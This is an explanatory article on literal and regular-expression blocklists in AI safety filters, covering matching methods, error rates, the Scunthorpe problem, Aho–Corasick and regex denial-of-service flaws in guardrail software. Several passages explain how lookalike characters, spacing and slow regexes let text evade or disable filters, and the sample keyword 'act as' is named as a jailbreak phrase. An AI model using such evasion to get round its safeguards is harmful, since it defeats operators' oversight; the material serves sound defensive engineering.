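# Regular expressions and literal keyword lists in AI safety filters

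## What string filters are and where AI systems use them

A string is a sequence of characters, and a string filter determines how to handle a text from its characters alone. It checks whether the text contains any word, phrase or pattern on a predefined list, called a blocklist. Companies that run chatbots apply string filters to the language model's input and output, and developers use them to clean training text. Web forums and email providers used them long before chatbots existed.

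A blocklist entry can be a literal string or a regular expression (regex). A literal string is one exact sequence of characters, while a regex is a pattern that describes a set of strings, so one regex can cover many spellings. Neither involves any learning. The usual alternative is a classifier, a model trained on examples to score text for harm, which can flag a sentence that contains no listed word. A string filter misses such sentences, but it takes little compute, and anyone who can read the list can find out why it blocked a message.

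A company may want to keep the code name of a confidential project, such as "silk lantern", out of conversations with its in-house chat assistant. The name consists of ordinary, harmless words, so a classifier trained to recognise violence or hatred is unlikely to flag it. Microsoft offers blocklists in its Azure AI Content Safety service for much the same reason. According to its guide, the default classifiers are enough for most moderation, but a customer may need to screen for terms that matter only in its own setting.

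### One message, step by step

An employee types "Who signed off the Silk Lantern budget?" but accidentally puts two spaces between "Silk" and "Lantern". The text reaches the filter before the model.

Many filters first normalise the text, or rewrite it into a standard form. Changing capitals to small letters and the double space to a single one in the employee's question produces "who signed off the silk lantern budget?". A filter that skips this step compares the original spelling with "silk lantern" and finds no match. Developers differ in how much they normalise. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), which used keywords to estimate how much of several training sets concerned cybersecurity, describes removing web and email addresses and normalising special characters and whitespace before matching without regard to case.

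The program then compares the normalised message with the blocklist. In the simplest method, it checks each position in the text in turn to see whether a blocklist entry begins there. At the fifth character, the "s" of "signed", the first two letters match "silk" but the third does not. At the twentieth, where the project name begins, all twelve characters match, including the space.

The operator's settings determine what happens after a match. The filter can block the message. NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration*, the manual for the regex checks in the NeMo Guardrails library, describes a fixed refusal, after which the exchange stops. The filter can also replace the matched phrase with a placeholder and let the rest through. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions both redaction and removal in describing how automated filtering treated the model's training text.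 Or the filter can just log the match. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a setting for word filters in Amazon's Bedrock service that reports the detection and takes no action.

String filters can log matches for reasons unrelated to safety. When Anthropic accidentally leaked source code on 31 March 2026, developers found that its coding assistant, Claude Code, checked for profanity and phrases such as "so frustrating". Futurism's *Rage Counter* identified the check as a regex, and Scientific American reported that it appears to log that the user expressed negativity.

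If nothing matches, the message goes to the model. The model usually receives the original text, because the filter uses the normalised version only for comparison.

### Where the filters run

The first place AI systems apply string filters is the user prompt, such as the employee's question. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a guardrail for a family of video-generating models from NVIDIA. The guardrail reduces each word of a prompt to its dictionary root and looks the roots up in a blocklist. If any root is on the list, it rejects the entire prompt. This check runs before a classifier that handles less obvious cases.

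Filters on model outputs cover a different risk, since an assistant can produce the project name even if the user never typed it. AWS says Bedrock's word filters look for exact matches in both prompts and model responses.

Many assistants also search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the model's input. An operator can filter those passages too. The NVIDIA library removes any passage that matches a retrieval pattern, and the model uses only the rest. An employee who asks about budgets may then receive an incomplete answer with no sign that a memo is missing.

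Finally, string filters can remove unwanted text from training data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a list of 7 to 45 strings for each behaviour it studies, and three of its four methods discard any text that contains one of them as a whole word, regardless of case. The lists mostly contain terms that name the behaviour outright, but those for drunk driving and cutting also include everyday words such as "car", "road", "blood" and "knife", to keep the data well away from the subject. Filtering on such common words also removes plenty of innocent text, which is acceptable when the only aim is a dataset that stays off a topic.

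String filters are attractive at the scale of a full training run mainly because they need little compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dual-use biology (knowledge with both peaceful and dangerous applications) from the training data of several language models. They used another model to extract key terms from 24,453 relevant documents, then checked every training document for those terms. This lookup cleared 91.58 per cent of the documents in the main training phase, so a slower classifier would only have to check the rest.

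Some strings are written so that filters can find them. Benchmark creators, who design tests of what models can do, often put a "canary string" with a unique identifier in their files so that developers can keep the test questions out of training data. Literal matching suits this job because ordinary text does not contain the identifier by chance, but it only works if somebody runs the filter. *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both reproduce canary strings, and that Google has chosen to filter benchmarks by other methods. The post describes those methods as weaker and says it is unclear whether canary strings have worked.

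Keyword filters also appear in a Chinese national standard for public generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), in effect since 1 November 2025. The standard lists keywords, alongside classifiers, among the acceptable ways to filter training data and to detect illegal or "unhealthy" user input. For models that run on a user's own device, providers are to review generated content with "technologies such as keyword libraries". An appendix of reference methods describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week.

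A user whose harmless prompt is refused can rephrase it or complain. But if a filter removes a harmless document from the training data, nobody outside the developer is likely to notice, and putting it back requires further training.

### Code points, tokens and what a reader sees

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard for encoding the world's scripts, gives every character a number called a code point, and a string filter ultimately compares these numbers. The letters of "silk" have the code points 115, 105, 108 and 107, while a capital S is 83. By this measure, "Silk" and "milk" are equally close to "silk" because each differs from it in one number out of four.

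The space in the middle of the project name also has a code point, 32. Web pages and word processors sometimes use a no-break space instead, code point 160, which keeps two words on the same line and normally looks identical on screen. An employee who copies the name from a web page can therefore paste a version that looks the same as the typed one but that a literal filter will miss. Letters can have lookalikes too, such as the Latin "a", which is 97, and the Cyrillic letter with the same shape, which is 1072. People read by shape and context, and normally never see the code points.

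The language model receives yet another version of the text, produced by a program called a tokenizer. The tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary (whole words, parts of words, sometimes single characters or bytes), and gives the model the index number of each piece. One tokenizer might split "silk lantern" into two tokens and another into three. An unusual spelling tends to break into more and shorter pieces. But developers train models on text full of capitals, hyphens and typing errors, and a model can often respond to an irregular spelling much as it would to the usual one. A message can therefore fail to match the blocklist and still get the answer its sender wanted.

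Tokens also make output filtering harder, because models generate text one token at a time and many services display it as it arrives. If a filter checks each piece separately, "silk" passes, then " lantern" passes, and the full name appears on the screen. To prevent this, the filter has to hold back any text that could be the start of an entry. For a literal entry of twelve characters, that means up to eleven, but a regex that matches strings of unlimited length sets no such limit.

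### Counting the errors

A false positive is harmless text that the filter flags. A false negative is text that it should have flagged but did not. Both are easy to count once a person has decided which messages the filter ought to catch. Suppose that the company's filter flags any message containing exactly "silk lantern", in small letters with one ordinary space, and does no normalising. These are ten invented messages:

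| Message | About the project? | Flagged? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does silk lantern launch? | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Send me the silk lantern budget. | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Who leads silk lantern now? | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| I bought a silk lantern for the porch. | No | Yes | False positive |
| How do I clean a silk lantern? | No | Yes | False positive |
| Is Silk Lantern over budget? | Yes | No | False negative |
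| Is the silk-lantern demo ready? | Yes | No | False negative |
| How late is the project named after a lamp? | Yes | No | False negative |
| Where can I buy silk scarves? | No | No | Correct |
| The lantern festival starts on Friday. | No | No | Correct |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that were flagged correctly. The filter flagged five messages, three of them correctly, so its precision is 3/5, or 60 per cent. Recall is the share of the messages the filter should have flagged that it did flag. Six messages concern the project and the filter flagged three of them, so its recall is 3/6, or 50 per cent.

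Precision also depends on how common the unwanted messages are, and they would be far rarer in real traffic than in this table. Suppose one message in a thousand concerns the project, and the filter flags half of those and one in a thousand of the rest. Out of a million messages, it flags 500 correctly and 999 wrongly. Its precision is then about 33 per cent, even though it lets 99.9 per cent of harmless messages through.

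The problem is worse with names because people share them. In late 2024, ChatGPT would not write "David Mayer", a name that a number of people have. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

Developers who filter training data often accept many false positives for the sake of recall. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI in the training data affects a model's behaviour, used a handwritten blocklist with entries such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". The stated aim was to catch all 230 documents that the researchers had labelled as discussing misaligned AI, while removing less than 10 per cent of the training data. The list also caught material on science, software, biology and military affairs. Even 100 per cent recall on those 230 documents would not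 show that the list works as well on new ones, since the researchers designed it around the labelled documents and new documents may use other words. O'Brien and colleagues also chose to over-filter, and the stricter version of their filter removed 8.42 per cent of documents in the main training phase using the blocklist alone.

One kind of error can sometimes be reduced by finding the entries that cause it. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* describes leaving 17 of 795 keywords out of the count because they produced so many false positives. False negatives occurred because the keywords were all English and missed text in other languages. The researchers excluded non-English prompts from the analysis, which makes the estimate fairer but would not help a filter that has to handle whatever users type.

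Better matching would fix some of the errors in the table. If the filter ignored capitalization, it would catch the sixth message, and precision and recall would both rise to 4/6 (about 67 per cent). A regex that also accepted a hyphen between the two words would catch the seventh, raising precision to 5/7 (71 per cent) and recall to 5/6 (83 per cent). A plain list could do the same with a second entry for the hyphenated spelling, but it would need another entry for each further variant someone thinks of, such as an underscore. A regex can cover these variants in one pattern, but it is harder to read, it may match text its author did not intend, and some regex programs become extremely slow on certain inputs.

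The remaining errors are harder to fix. The question about a project named after a lamp contains no phrase on the blocklist. The two messages about household lanterns contain a phrase identical to the project name. A rule could let both through by ignoring the phrase whenever "a" comes before it, but the same rule would let through "Do we have a silk lantern budget?". Anyone choosing between the two kinds of entry therefore needs to know the advantages and drawbacks of a regex compared with a plain list, and which messages neither can sort correctly.

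## Matching literal words and phrases

Two filters with the same blocklist can block different messages, because developers define a match differently. Suppose employees shorten the project name to "silk", and the company adds that word to its list.

A filter that uses substring matching looks for the four letters anywhere in the text, even in the middle of a longer word. PromptGate's *Keyword Blocklist*, the manual for a product that screens requests to language models, gives the example that "foo" matches "foobar". Whole-word matching accepts the four letters only if no other letter or digit touches them on either side. Word-form matching reduces the words in the message and on the list to a base form before comparing them, so that singular and plural count as the same word. The entry "silk" then gives these results:

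| Text | Substring | Whole-word | Word-form |
|---|---|---|---|
| silk | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| silks | Hit | Miss | Hit |
| silkworm | Hit | Miss | Miss |
| silk-lantern | Hit | Hit | Hit |

The last row assumes the program treats a hyphen as a gap between words. If it treats the hyphen as part of the word, "silk-lantern" is a single word, and only the substring filter finds "silk" in it.

Stemmers and lemmatisers are two common tools for finding a word's base form. A stemmer cuts off endings by rule, which is fast but sometimes merges unrelated words. The Porter stemmer, widely used for English, turns both "universe" and "university" into "univers", so a blocklist entry for either would catch both. A lemmatiser looks up the dictionary form instead, so it keeps those two words separate and can connect "mice" with "mouse", which a stemmer can't match by removing endings. NVIDIA's guardrail for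 its Cosmos video models uses a lemmatiser. However, a lemmatiser needs a dictionary for each language and may not recognise slang or invented names.

Substring matching misses the least and flags the most innocent text, especially when entries are short. The full twelve-character name "silk lantern" rarely occurs inside anything else, so a substring filter can use it safely and will catch "silk lanterns" as well. The shorter entry "silk" would flag questions about silkworms, silkscreen printing and silky hair.

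### The Scunthorpe problem

In April 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped people in Scunthorpe, a town in northern England, from creating accounts. The second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity, and AOL's profanity filter looked for it as a substring. People now use "the Scunthorpe problem" for any case where a filter blocks an innocent word because it contains a banned one.

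Craig Cockburn ran into this problem at least three times. In February 2004 he reported that Hotmail would not accept his surname. Hotmail first told him to replace the "o" with a zero, as a spammer would to get past the filter, and later lifted the ban. He also had trouble with his email at work because his job title included "specialist", which contains "Cialis", a drug that spammers often advertise. In 2010 he had a similar problem with his surname when he tried to register on the BBC's website.

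The banned letters can even come from two different words. In January 2014, some British internet providers reportedly blocked files from the game League of Legends. One file was named "VarusExpirationTimer", where the end of "Varus" and the start of "Expiration" spell "sex". The German word for a state examination, "Staatsexamen", contains the same three letters.

A filter that edits text can corrupt it without anyone noticing at first. In 2001 Yahoo! Mail began replacing terms that attackers could use to run code inside an email. The filter changed the JavaScript command "eval" to "review" but ignored word boundaries, so "medieval" became "medireview". A filter that redacts training data could introduce similar errors into thousands of documents.

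Whole-word matching would have prevented all of these mistakes except the one in the file name, where the outcome depends on how the program divides "VarusExpirationTimer" into words. It does not prevent mistakes when an innocent word is spelled exactly like a banned one. In 2006 a local council's filter blocked a Manchester man's emails about a planning application because he had used "erection" to mean a building. In 2008 the news site OneNewsNow automatically replaced "gay" with "homosexual" in an agency report, so the sprinter Tyson Gay appeared as "Tyson Homosexual".

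Operators can also keep a list of exceptions. When the free wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's name in 2008, the town added the name to the filter's exceptions. An exception should excuse only the matched word. If "Scunthorpe" excused the whole message, anyone could get an obscene message through by adding that word. Exceptions also tend to be added late, because operators usually learn of an error only after it has affected someone.

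Companies still change names to avoid these filters. In October 2026, the games publisher Chaosium cited the Scunthorpe problem as a primary reason for renaming a god in its forthcoming products. It said automatic filters had been flagging the old name as containing a racial slur.

### Scripts without spaces

Whole-word matching needs something to mark the edges of words. Chinese writers put no spaces between words, and Thai writers use spaces mainly between phrases and sentences. In a Chinese message, the project name, 丝绸灯笼, will usually have another character directly before or after it, so a filter that requires a space or punctuation mark on both sides will miss most mentions.

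A substring filter matches a listed term wherever its characters appear in sequence, even when they belong to two different words. The Chinese word for "kimono" is 和服. The same two characters appear in 产品和服务, "products and services", where 和 means "and" and 服 begins 服务, the word for "services". A filter that blocked 和服 would also block a good deal of ordinary business correspondence.

Single-character entries cause even more trouble. In July 2011, after claims that the former Chinese leader Jiang Zemin had died, search services in China blocked his surname, 江. The character also means "river", so searches for the Yangtze, 长江, returned a notice that the law did not permit showing the results.

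A filter can first run a segmenter, a program that divides text into words using a dictionary or a trained model. Some strings have more than one valid division. The Thai letters ตากลม mean "round eyes" if the first word has two letters, and "exposed to the wind" if it has three. A filter with an entry for "wind" will match only if the segmenter produces the second division. Newly invented code names are also hard to segment, because the segmenter's dictionary is unlikely to contain them.

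Whole-word matching can also fail in languages that put spaces between words. German joins "silk" and "lantern" into one word, "Seidenlaterne", so a whole-word entry for "Laterne" will not match it.

### Searching for many entries at once

Trying every entry at every position gets slower as the list grows. Margaret Corasick ran into this problem at Bell Labs in the 1970s. She had written a program that searched tapes of publications for one keyword after another, and one bibliographer's search reached the $600 limit on computer use before it finished. At a seminar she met Alfred Aho, who suggested a faster approach, and her new program did the same search for $25. In 1975 they published the method, now called the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which looks for all the entries at the same time.

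If a list consists of "lan" (a local computer network), "ant" and "tern" (a seabird), the text "lantern" contains all three words.

The program first builds a trie, a tree that stores words letter by letter. From an empty root, "lan" adds three nodes, which stand for "l", "la" and "lan". The word "ant" adds three more and "tern" adds four. The program marks the last node of each word as a complete entry. Words that begin alike share nodes, so "land" would add only one.

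Next, the program gives each node a failure link to the node where the search should continue if the next letter fits no branch. To find it, the program drops one or more letters from the front of the node's letters and looks for the longest remainder that begins an entry. For "lan", that remainder is "an", which begins "ant", so "lan" links to "an". Likewise, "la" links to "a", and "ant" links to "t", the beginning of "tern". The other seven nodes have no such remainder, so they link to the root.

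The program then reads the text once, from left to right:

| Letter read | Movement in the trie | Entry found |
|---|---|---|
| l | From the root to "l" | |
| a | To "la" | |
| n | To "lan" | lan |
| t | No branch for "t", so by failure link to "an", then to "ant" | ant |
| e | No branch for "e", so by failure link to "t", then to "te" | |
| r | To "ter" | |
| n | To "tern" | tern |

The program found three overlapping words without rereading a letter. If the list also contained "lantern", the scan would follow that longer branch and pass through "lant" instead of "ant". The algorithm adds another link from "lant" to "ant" so that it still reports "ant".

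All of these are substring matches. A whole-word filter can use the same algorithm and then check the characters on either side of each match. It would discard all three matches in "lantern" because each has a letter next to it.

Let m be the total number of characters in the entries, n the number of characters in the text and z the number of matches. The running time is O(m + n + z), meaning that it grows in proportion to their sum. The program builds the trie and the links once for each version of the list, which takes O(m). Scanning a message takes O(n + z). Failure links add little time because each letter takes the program at most one level deeper into the trie and each failure link takes it back up at least one level, so it can never follow more failure links than the number of letters it has read. For "lantern" it read seven letters and followed two links.

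The maximum number of moves Aho–Corasick makes does not depend on the number of entries. For a message of 1,000 characters, it makes at most 2,000 moves, plus a little work for each match, whether the list has ten entries or 10,000. The simple method makes about 10,000 attempts with the shorter list and 10 million with the longer one. The longer list needs more memory for Aho–Corasick's trie. Ten thousand entries of twelve characters can take up 120,000 nodes, and a trie that size may not fit in the processor's fastest memory, which slows each move somewhat. The program also has to update the trie whenever the operator changes the list.

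For a single chat message, even the slower method is usually fast enough. PromptGate, which compares the input with each entry in turn, reports a time of about 10 microseconds for 100 words. At the same rate, 10,000 words would take about a millisecond, much less than a language model normally needs to write a reply. A faster method matters more to a developer who has to scan millions of training documents for thousands of terms.

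### What current services offer

Amazon and Microsoft both let customers upload their own lists. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas* gives the limits for Bedrock as of May 2026. Microsoft's guides give the limits for two services, Azure AI Content Safety and Foundry, its platform for running models.

| Service | Number of entries | Longest entry |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock word filter | 10,000 per list | Three words, 100 characters |
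| Azure AI Content Safety | 10,000 across all lists | 128 characters |
| Microsoft Foundry | 10,000 per list | 1,000 characters |

Bedrock still allows 10,000 phrases of up to three words each, the same limit as when AWS released the feature for general use in April 2024. Customers cannot request an increase. "Silk lantern" fits, but "the silk lantern launch" is one word too long.

AWS describes the matching as "exact" but doesn't specify whether "silk" would match inside "silkworm". Microsoft's guide to blocklists for Azure AI Content Safety doesn't specify this either. An operator should test a few harmless words, such as the four in the table above, before relying on either service. Microsoft warns that blocklist changes usually take up to five minutes to take effect, so testing straight after an edit can mislead.

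Exact matching also misses misspellings. In June 2025, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced a setting that handles typing errors better and supports up to 60 languages. It applies to content filters and to denied topics, which are subjects a customer has told the service to refuse. The announcement does not extend it to the word filter, so a customer who lists "silk lantern" may not catch "silk lantren".

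Some services supply ready-made lists. Bedrock has a profanity list that AWS continually updates, which saves work but means the filter may start blocking a word without the customer deciding to block it. Foundry has an English profanity list from Microsoft. Azure AI Content Safety has none. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the service relies on its models to detect harmful content and offers lists only for a customer's own terms, whereas the older Azure Content Moderator had a built-in list.

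### Advantages and costs of a list

Someone with no training in machine learning can read a blocklist and find mistakes in it. Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails*, the manual for another such product, lists "act as" among its sample keywords and says to reject any request that contains it. People use the phrase when they try to talk a model out of its rules, but also in ordinary questions, such as who will act as treasurer. If the filter matches substrings, the entry would also block "impact assessment", because "act as" spans the two words. A reviewer can spot this by reading the entry, but would find a similar error in a classifier only through testing.

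At five seconds per entry, a reviewer would need almost 14 hours to read a list of 10,000 entries. The reviewer must also know which list is in force. In PromptGate, a project's list replaces the company-wide list instead of adding to it, so a team that uploads a list of competitors' names can disable the company-wide entry for "silk lantern" without editing it.

After a match, Azure AI Content Safety returns the list's name and the matching entry's identifier and text, as in Microsoft's sample response. AWS's *GuardrailCustomWord* defines a field for the match in Bedrock's results. The operator can then correct or delete the matching entry without changing the rest. Foundry may be less specific, because Microsoft's sample result for a blocked reply identifies only the list.

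This openness is a problem when the list is secret. By default, PromptGate includes the matched word in the error message, and its manual warns that this can leak a sensitive list. An employee who tries a few likely code names and gets an error that quotes "silk lantern" learns that the name is on the list. It is safer to record the matched entry in a log that only the operator can see and give the user a general refusal.

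A list is also easy to translate in principle. PromptGate advises against using its filter for several languages unless the customer lists the equivalents in each one. Even that may not be enough, because many languages change the form of a word according to its role in the sentence. The Finnish for "silk lantern" is "silkkilyhty", but "of the silk lantern" is "silkkilyhdyn". The "t" becomes a "d", so even a substring filter with the basic form will miss it. Finnish has about fifteen grammatical cases, each with a singular and a plural.

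A name in English can also need several entries. Suppose a whole-word filter treats each spelling as a separate string, and the company wants to match "silk" or "silks" followed by "lantern" or "lanterns", with a space, a hyphen, an underscore or nothing in between. That takes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 entries for one name. At that rate, a service with room for 10,000 entries could cover 625 names, and it would still miss any spelling not listed. Substring matching would halve the number of entries, since "lantern" also matches "lanterns". Foundry accepts a regex in place of a literal entry, and a single regex can match all 16 spellings.

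## Matching with compiled regular expressions

Most characters in a regex stand for themselves, so `silk lantern` is a regex that matches those twelve characters. A few characters have special meanings that let one pattern cover several spellings. For example, `\bsilk[\s_-]+lanterns?\b` catches most of the ways an employee might write the project name, and an author can build it one piece at a time.

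### Building a pattern

A vertical bar means "or", which programmers call alternation. The regex `silk lantern|silk-lantern` matches the name with a space or a hyphen. So does `silk( |-)lantern`, where the parentheses limit the choice to the character between the two words.

If the alternatives are single characters, a character class is shorter. It is written in square brackets and matches any one of the characters inside them, so `silk[ _-]lantern` accepts a space, an underscore or a hyphen between the two words. Common classes have abbreviations. `\s` matches any whitespace character, including a tab or a line break, `\d` matches a digit, and `\w` matches a "word character" (a letter, a digit or an underscore). With `\s` in place of the space, the pattern becomes `silk[\s_-]lantern`.

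This still misses the name with two spaces, because a class matches only one character. A repetition sign sets how many times the item before it may occur: `?` means at most once, `*` means zero or more times, and `+` means at least once. The pattern `silk[\s_-]+lanterns?` therefore allows a gap of one or more characters and an optional plural "s".

It would also match the first part of "silk lanternfish". To prevent that, the author adds the word boundary `\b` at both ends. It matches a position instead of a character: a place where a word character has something other than a word character, or nothing at all, next to it. The finished pattern gives these results:

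| Text | Match? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| silk_lanterns | Yes | The class accepts the underscore, and `s?` accepts the plural |
| silk - lantern | Yes | `+` accepts all three characters in the gap |
| silk lanternfish | No | A letter follows "lantern", so there is no boundary |
| silklantern | No | `+` needs at least one character in the gap |
| my_silk lantern | No | The underscore is a word character, so there is no boundary before "silk" |

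Changing `+` to `*` makes the pattern match "silklantern". Also adding `s?` after "silk" gives `\bsilks?[\s_-]*lanterns?\b`, which matches all 16 spellings that would otherwise need separate list entries.

The underscore is harder to handle, and it matters because people paste file names such as "2026_silk lantern budget.xlsx". One solution is to replace the first `\b` with `(^|[^A-Za-z0-9])`, which matches the start of the text or any character except an unaccented letter or a digit. This catches the file name, but the underscore becomes part of the match, so a filter that redacts matches would delete it too.

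The pattern can also match text unrelated to the project. Because `\s` matches line breaks, a shopping list with "silk" on one line and "lanterns" on the next would trigger the filter.

### Lists as regular expressions

Joining the entries of a finite list with vertical bars turns the list into a regex. A list of "silk lantern", "blue heron" and "node.js" becomes `silk lantern|blue heron|node\.js`. The backslash makes the dot literal. Without it, the dot would match any character, and the filter would also flag "node-js".

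Not every regex can be rewritten as a keyword list. The pattern `silk[\s_-]+lanterns?` allows a gap of any length between the words, so no finite list can contain every spelling it matches. A regex can express everything a list can and more, but a list is easier to read, runs at a more predictable speed and fails in simpler ways.

Software engineers often struggle to write patterns that neither accept too much nor reject valid text, according to *Is Reuse All You Need?* (2025). Tests would help, but *Demystifying Regular Expression Bugs* (2021) found that only 48.88 per cent of the proposed code changes involving regexes also changed test code. Both studies cover software in general, but anyone editing a blocklist faces the same difficulty. The ten messages about the silk lantern project could serve as a small test set to run after every edit.

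Joining many entries into one regex has its own disadvantages. If a log records only which regex matched, the operator can't tell which of 10,000 alternatives was responsible. Order can matter too. Barrière and Pit-Claudel (2023) explain in *Linear Matching of JavaScript Regular Expressions* that most modern matching engines give priority to the alternative on the left, even when a later one would match more text. With `silk|silk lantern`, a filter that redacts matches would remove "silk" and leave " lantern". Putting longer entries first avoids this.

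### Compiling a pattern and running it

A program has to compile a regex before it can search with it. *Adding linear-time lookbehinds to RE2*, a guide from the Swiss university EPFL, describes the steps in RE2, Google's regex library. RE2 first parses the regex into a tree that shows which parts belong together. It then builds an automaton from the tree, which is a set of states with rules for which character leads from one to another. Finally, it chooses one of several matching methods and runs the automaton on the text.

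A filter can compile each regex once, when it starts, and reuse the result for every message. Compiling at startup also exposes syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, before any message arrives, but it doesn't detect a valid regex that matches the wrong strings.

Engines differ mainly in how they handle choices in a pattern. A backtracking engine tries one possibility at a time and, when one fails, returns to an earlier choice to try another. An automaton engine follows all the possibilities together as it reads the text. Python and JavaScript normally use backtracking, while RE2, Go and Rust use automata. *Towards the Systematic Testing of Regular Expression Engines* (2026) describes hybrid engines as using automata where possible and backtracking for features that need it.

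Backtracking is often harmless. Suppose the text is "silk lamp" with three spaces between the words. `[\s_-]+` first takes all three, and the engine matches "la" before it finds an "m" where the pattern requires an "n". It then backtracks to try two spaces, then one. Each time it finds a space where the pattern requires an "l", so the attempt fails after a few extra steps.

The regex `(a*)*b` can take far longer. It matches any number of a's followed by a "b", just as `a*b` does, but the second star allows the engine to divide the same a's into groups in different ways. If the text is "aaa", a backtracking engine that starts at the first letter tries these divisions in turn:

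1. aaa
2. aa, a
3. a, aa
4. a, a, a

Each attempt fails because there is no "b" at the end. A fourth "a" would double the number of divisions to eight, since it could either join the last group or start a new one. For n letters there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ divisions, and the engine has to rule out all of them before it can report that nothing matches. EPFL gives timings for this regex in JavaScript:

| Number of a's | Possible divisions | Time with backtracking | Letters an automaton engine reads |
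|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16.8 million | 0.35 seconds | 25 |
| 30 | 537 million | 3.6 seconds | 30 |
| 35 | 17.2 billion | 37 seconds | 35 |

The time grows about tenfold with every five added letters, which is slower than the 32-fold growth in the number of divisions but still exponential. At this rate, 60 a's would take about six weeks.

An automaton for this regex needs only two states. In the first, an "a" leaves it there and a "b" moves it to the second, which means it has found a match. After "aaa" it is still in the first state, so the engine reports no match after three steps. The groups in the regex do not change this. Barrière and Pit-Claudel explain that two attempts that reach the same state at the same place in the text can only continue in the same ways, so the engine needs to follow just one of them. The work therefore grows at most in proportion to the length of the regex multiplied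 by the length of the text.

Automaton engines can be slower than backtracking engines. Google's *RE2, a regular expression library* explains that a backtracking engine does well when the first alternative is usually the right one, while RE2 has the overhead of following every alternative. RE2 also lacks features such as lookaheads (conditions on the text that follows) and backreferences (which match a repeat of earlier text), though a blocklist rarely needs backreferences.

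### Regular-expression denial of service

An attacker who knows that a service uses a slow regex can send text that keeps its processors busy, so other users get no response. Security researchers call this regular-expression denial of service, or ReDoS.

A small edit can make a pattern vulnerable to excessive backtracking. To catch "silklantern" as well as "silk lantern", someone might write `silk([\s_-]+)*lantern` instead of the simpler `silk[\s_-]*lantern`. Both match the same strings, but the first has one repetition inside another, like `(a*)*b`. If a message contains "silk" followed by 35 spaces but no "lantern", there are about 17 billion ways to divide the spaces, and a backtracking engine without protection against this may try them all.

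On 2 July 2019 a regex caused a 27-minute outage at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, traces the outage to a new firewall rule meant to detect attempts to inject code into web pages. The critical part of the rule's regex was equivalent to `.*.*=.*`, in which the first two `.*` can divide the text before the equals sign in many ways. A backtracking engine takes 23 steps to match "x=x", 555 steps to match the same text with 20 x's after the equals sign, and 4,067 steps to find no match in 20 x's without an equals sign.

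Cloudflare had meant the rule only to log matches while engineers measured its errors, but the engine still had to run the regex. The tests before release checked which requests the rules flagged, but not how much processor time the rules used. The change reached the whole network within seconds, and processor use across it rose to nearly 100 per cent. Afterwards, Cloudflare inspected all 3,868 of its managed firewall rules by hand and planned to move to RE2 or Rust's engine. An AI company that tests a new blocklist entry in log-only mode would run the same risk.

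Matching can cause an outage even when its running time isn't exponential. In 2016 one malformed post brought down the programming site Stack Overflow (ADTmag, *Malformed Stack Overflow Post Chokes Regex, Crashes Site*, 2016). The site trimmed whitespace with a regex that behaved like `\s+$`, where `$` means the end of the text. The post had about 20,000 whitespace characters in a row, followed by other text. The engine tried to match from the first one, failed at the end of the run, started again from the second, and so on. This takes 20,000 + 19,999 + … + 1, or about 200 million, checks. A chat filter that tidies whitespace with a similar regex could fail in the same way before it checks the blocklist.

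The slow cases are usually those where the text doesn't match, and most messages a filter checks don't. The blog post *what 262,715 regex questions on stack overflow haven't answered* gives timings for `(.*)sol(.*)`, a regex that looks harmless. Python's standard engine took about 0.25 milliseconds on text that matched, but 22.4 seconds on 100 kilobytes of text that didn't. The post promotes its author's own engine, but both of these timings are for Python's. A filter that only needs to find "sol" can leave out both `.*` parts and avoid the problem.

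### Flaws in AI software

Several AI programs have had ReDoS flaws. vLLM, a program for running language models, used a regex with nested repetitions to recognise when a model was calling an outside tool. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-48887* (2025), an attacker could exploit this regex to slow the service severely or make it unavailable. Version 0.9.0 fixed the flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2025-6051* (2025) describes another flaw in Transformers, a widely used Hugging Face library, where long sequences of digits could overload a function that rewrites numbers in a standard form.

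In July 2026 the software company Red Hat disclosed a flaw in guardrails-detectors, a safety filter included in its OpenShift AI platform. The filter checks text for applications built on language models. Its regex detector accepted patterns from whoever sent the request and ran them in Python's backtracking engine with no time limit. According to the bug report, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-15154 guardrails-detectors* (2026), a single request could occupy one worker process indefinitely. The standard setup had four workers, so four requests could disable the detector.

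While the detector was unavailable, the system either blocked every message, so nobody could use the model, or let messages through unfiltered, depending on the operator's settings. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-15154* rates the impact as moderate and says an attacker would need access to an adjacent network because end users don't contact the detector directly. MITRE's *Guardrails-detectors* (2026), the official record, lists corrected versions and includes an assessment from the day of disclosure that found no known exploitation.

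In August 2026, the vulnerability database GCVE recorded a flaw in NLTK, a language-processing library, that also came from accepting regexes from users. An automaton engine would have helped in both cases. Google designed one such engine, RE2, to run regexes from untrusted users, and it limits both matching time and memory use.

### How common the problem is and how to prevent it

*An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools* (Mahassadi, Khoury and colleagues, 2026) collected 490 publicly reported ReDoS flaws in software of all kinds. Reports peaked at 103 in 2020 and have since continued at about 60 a year.

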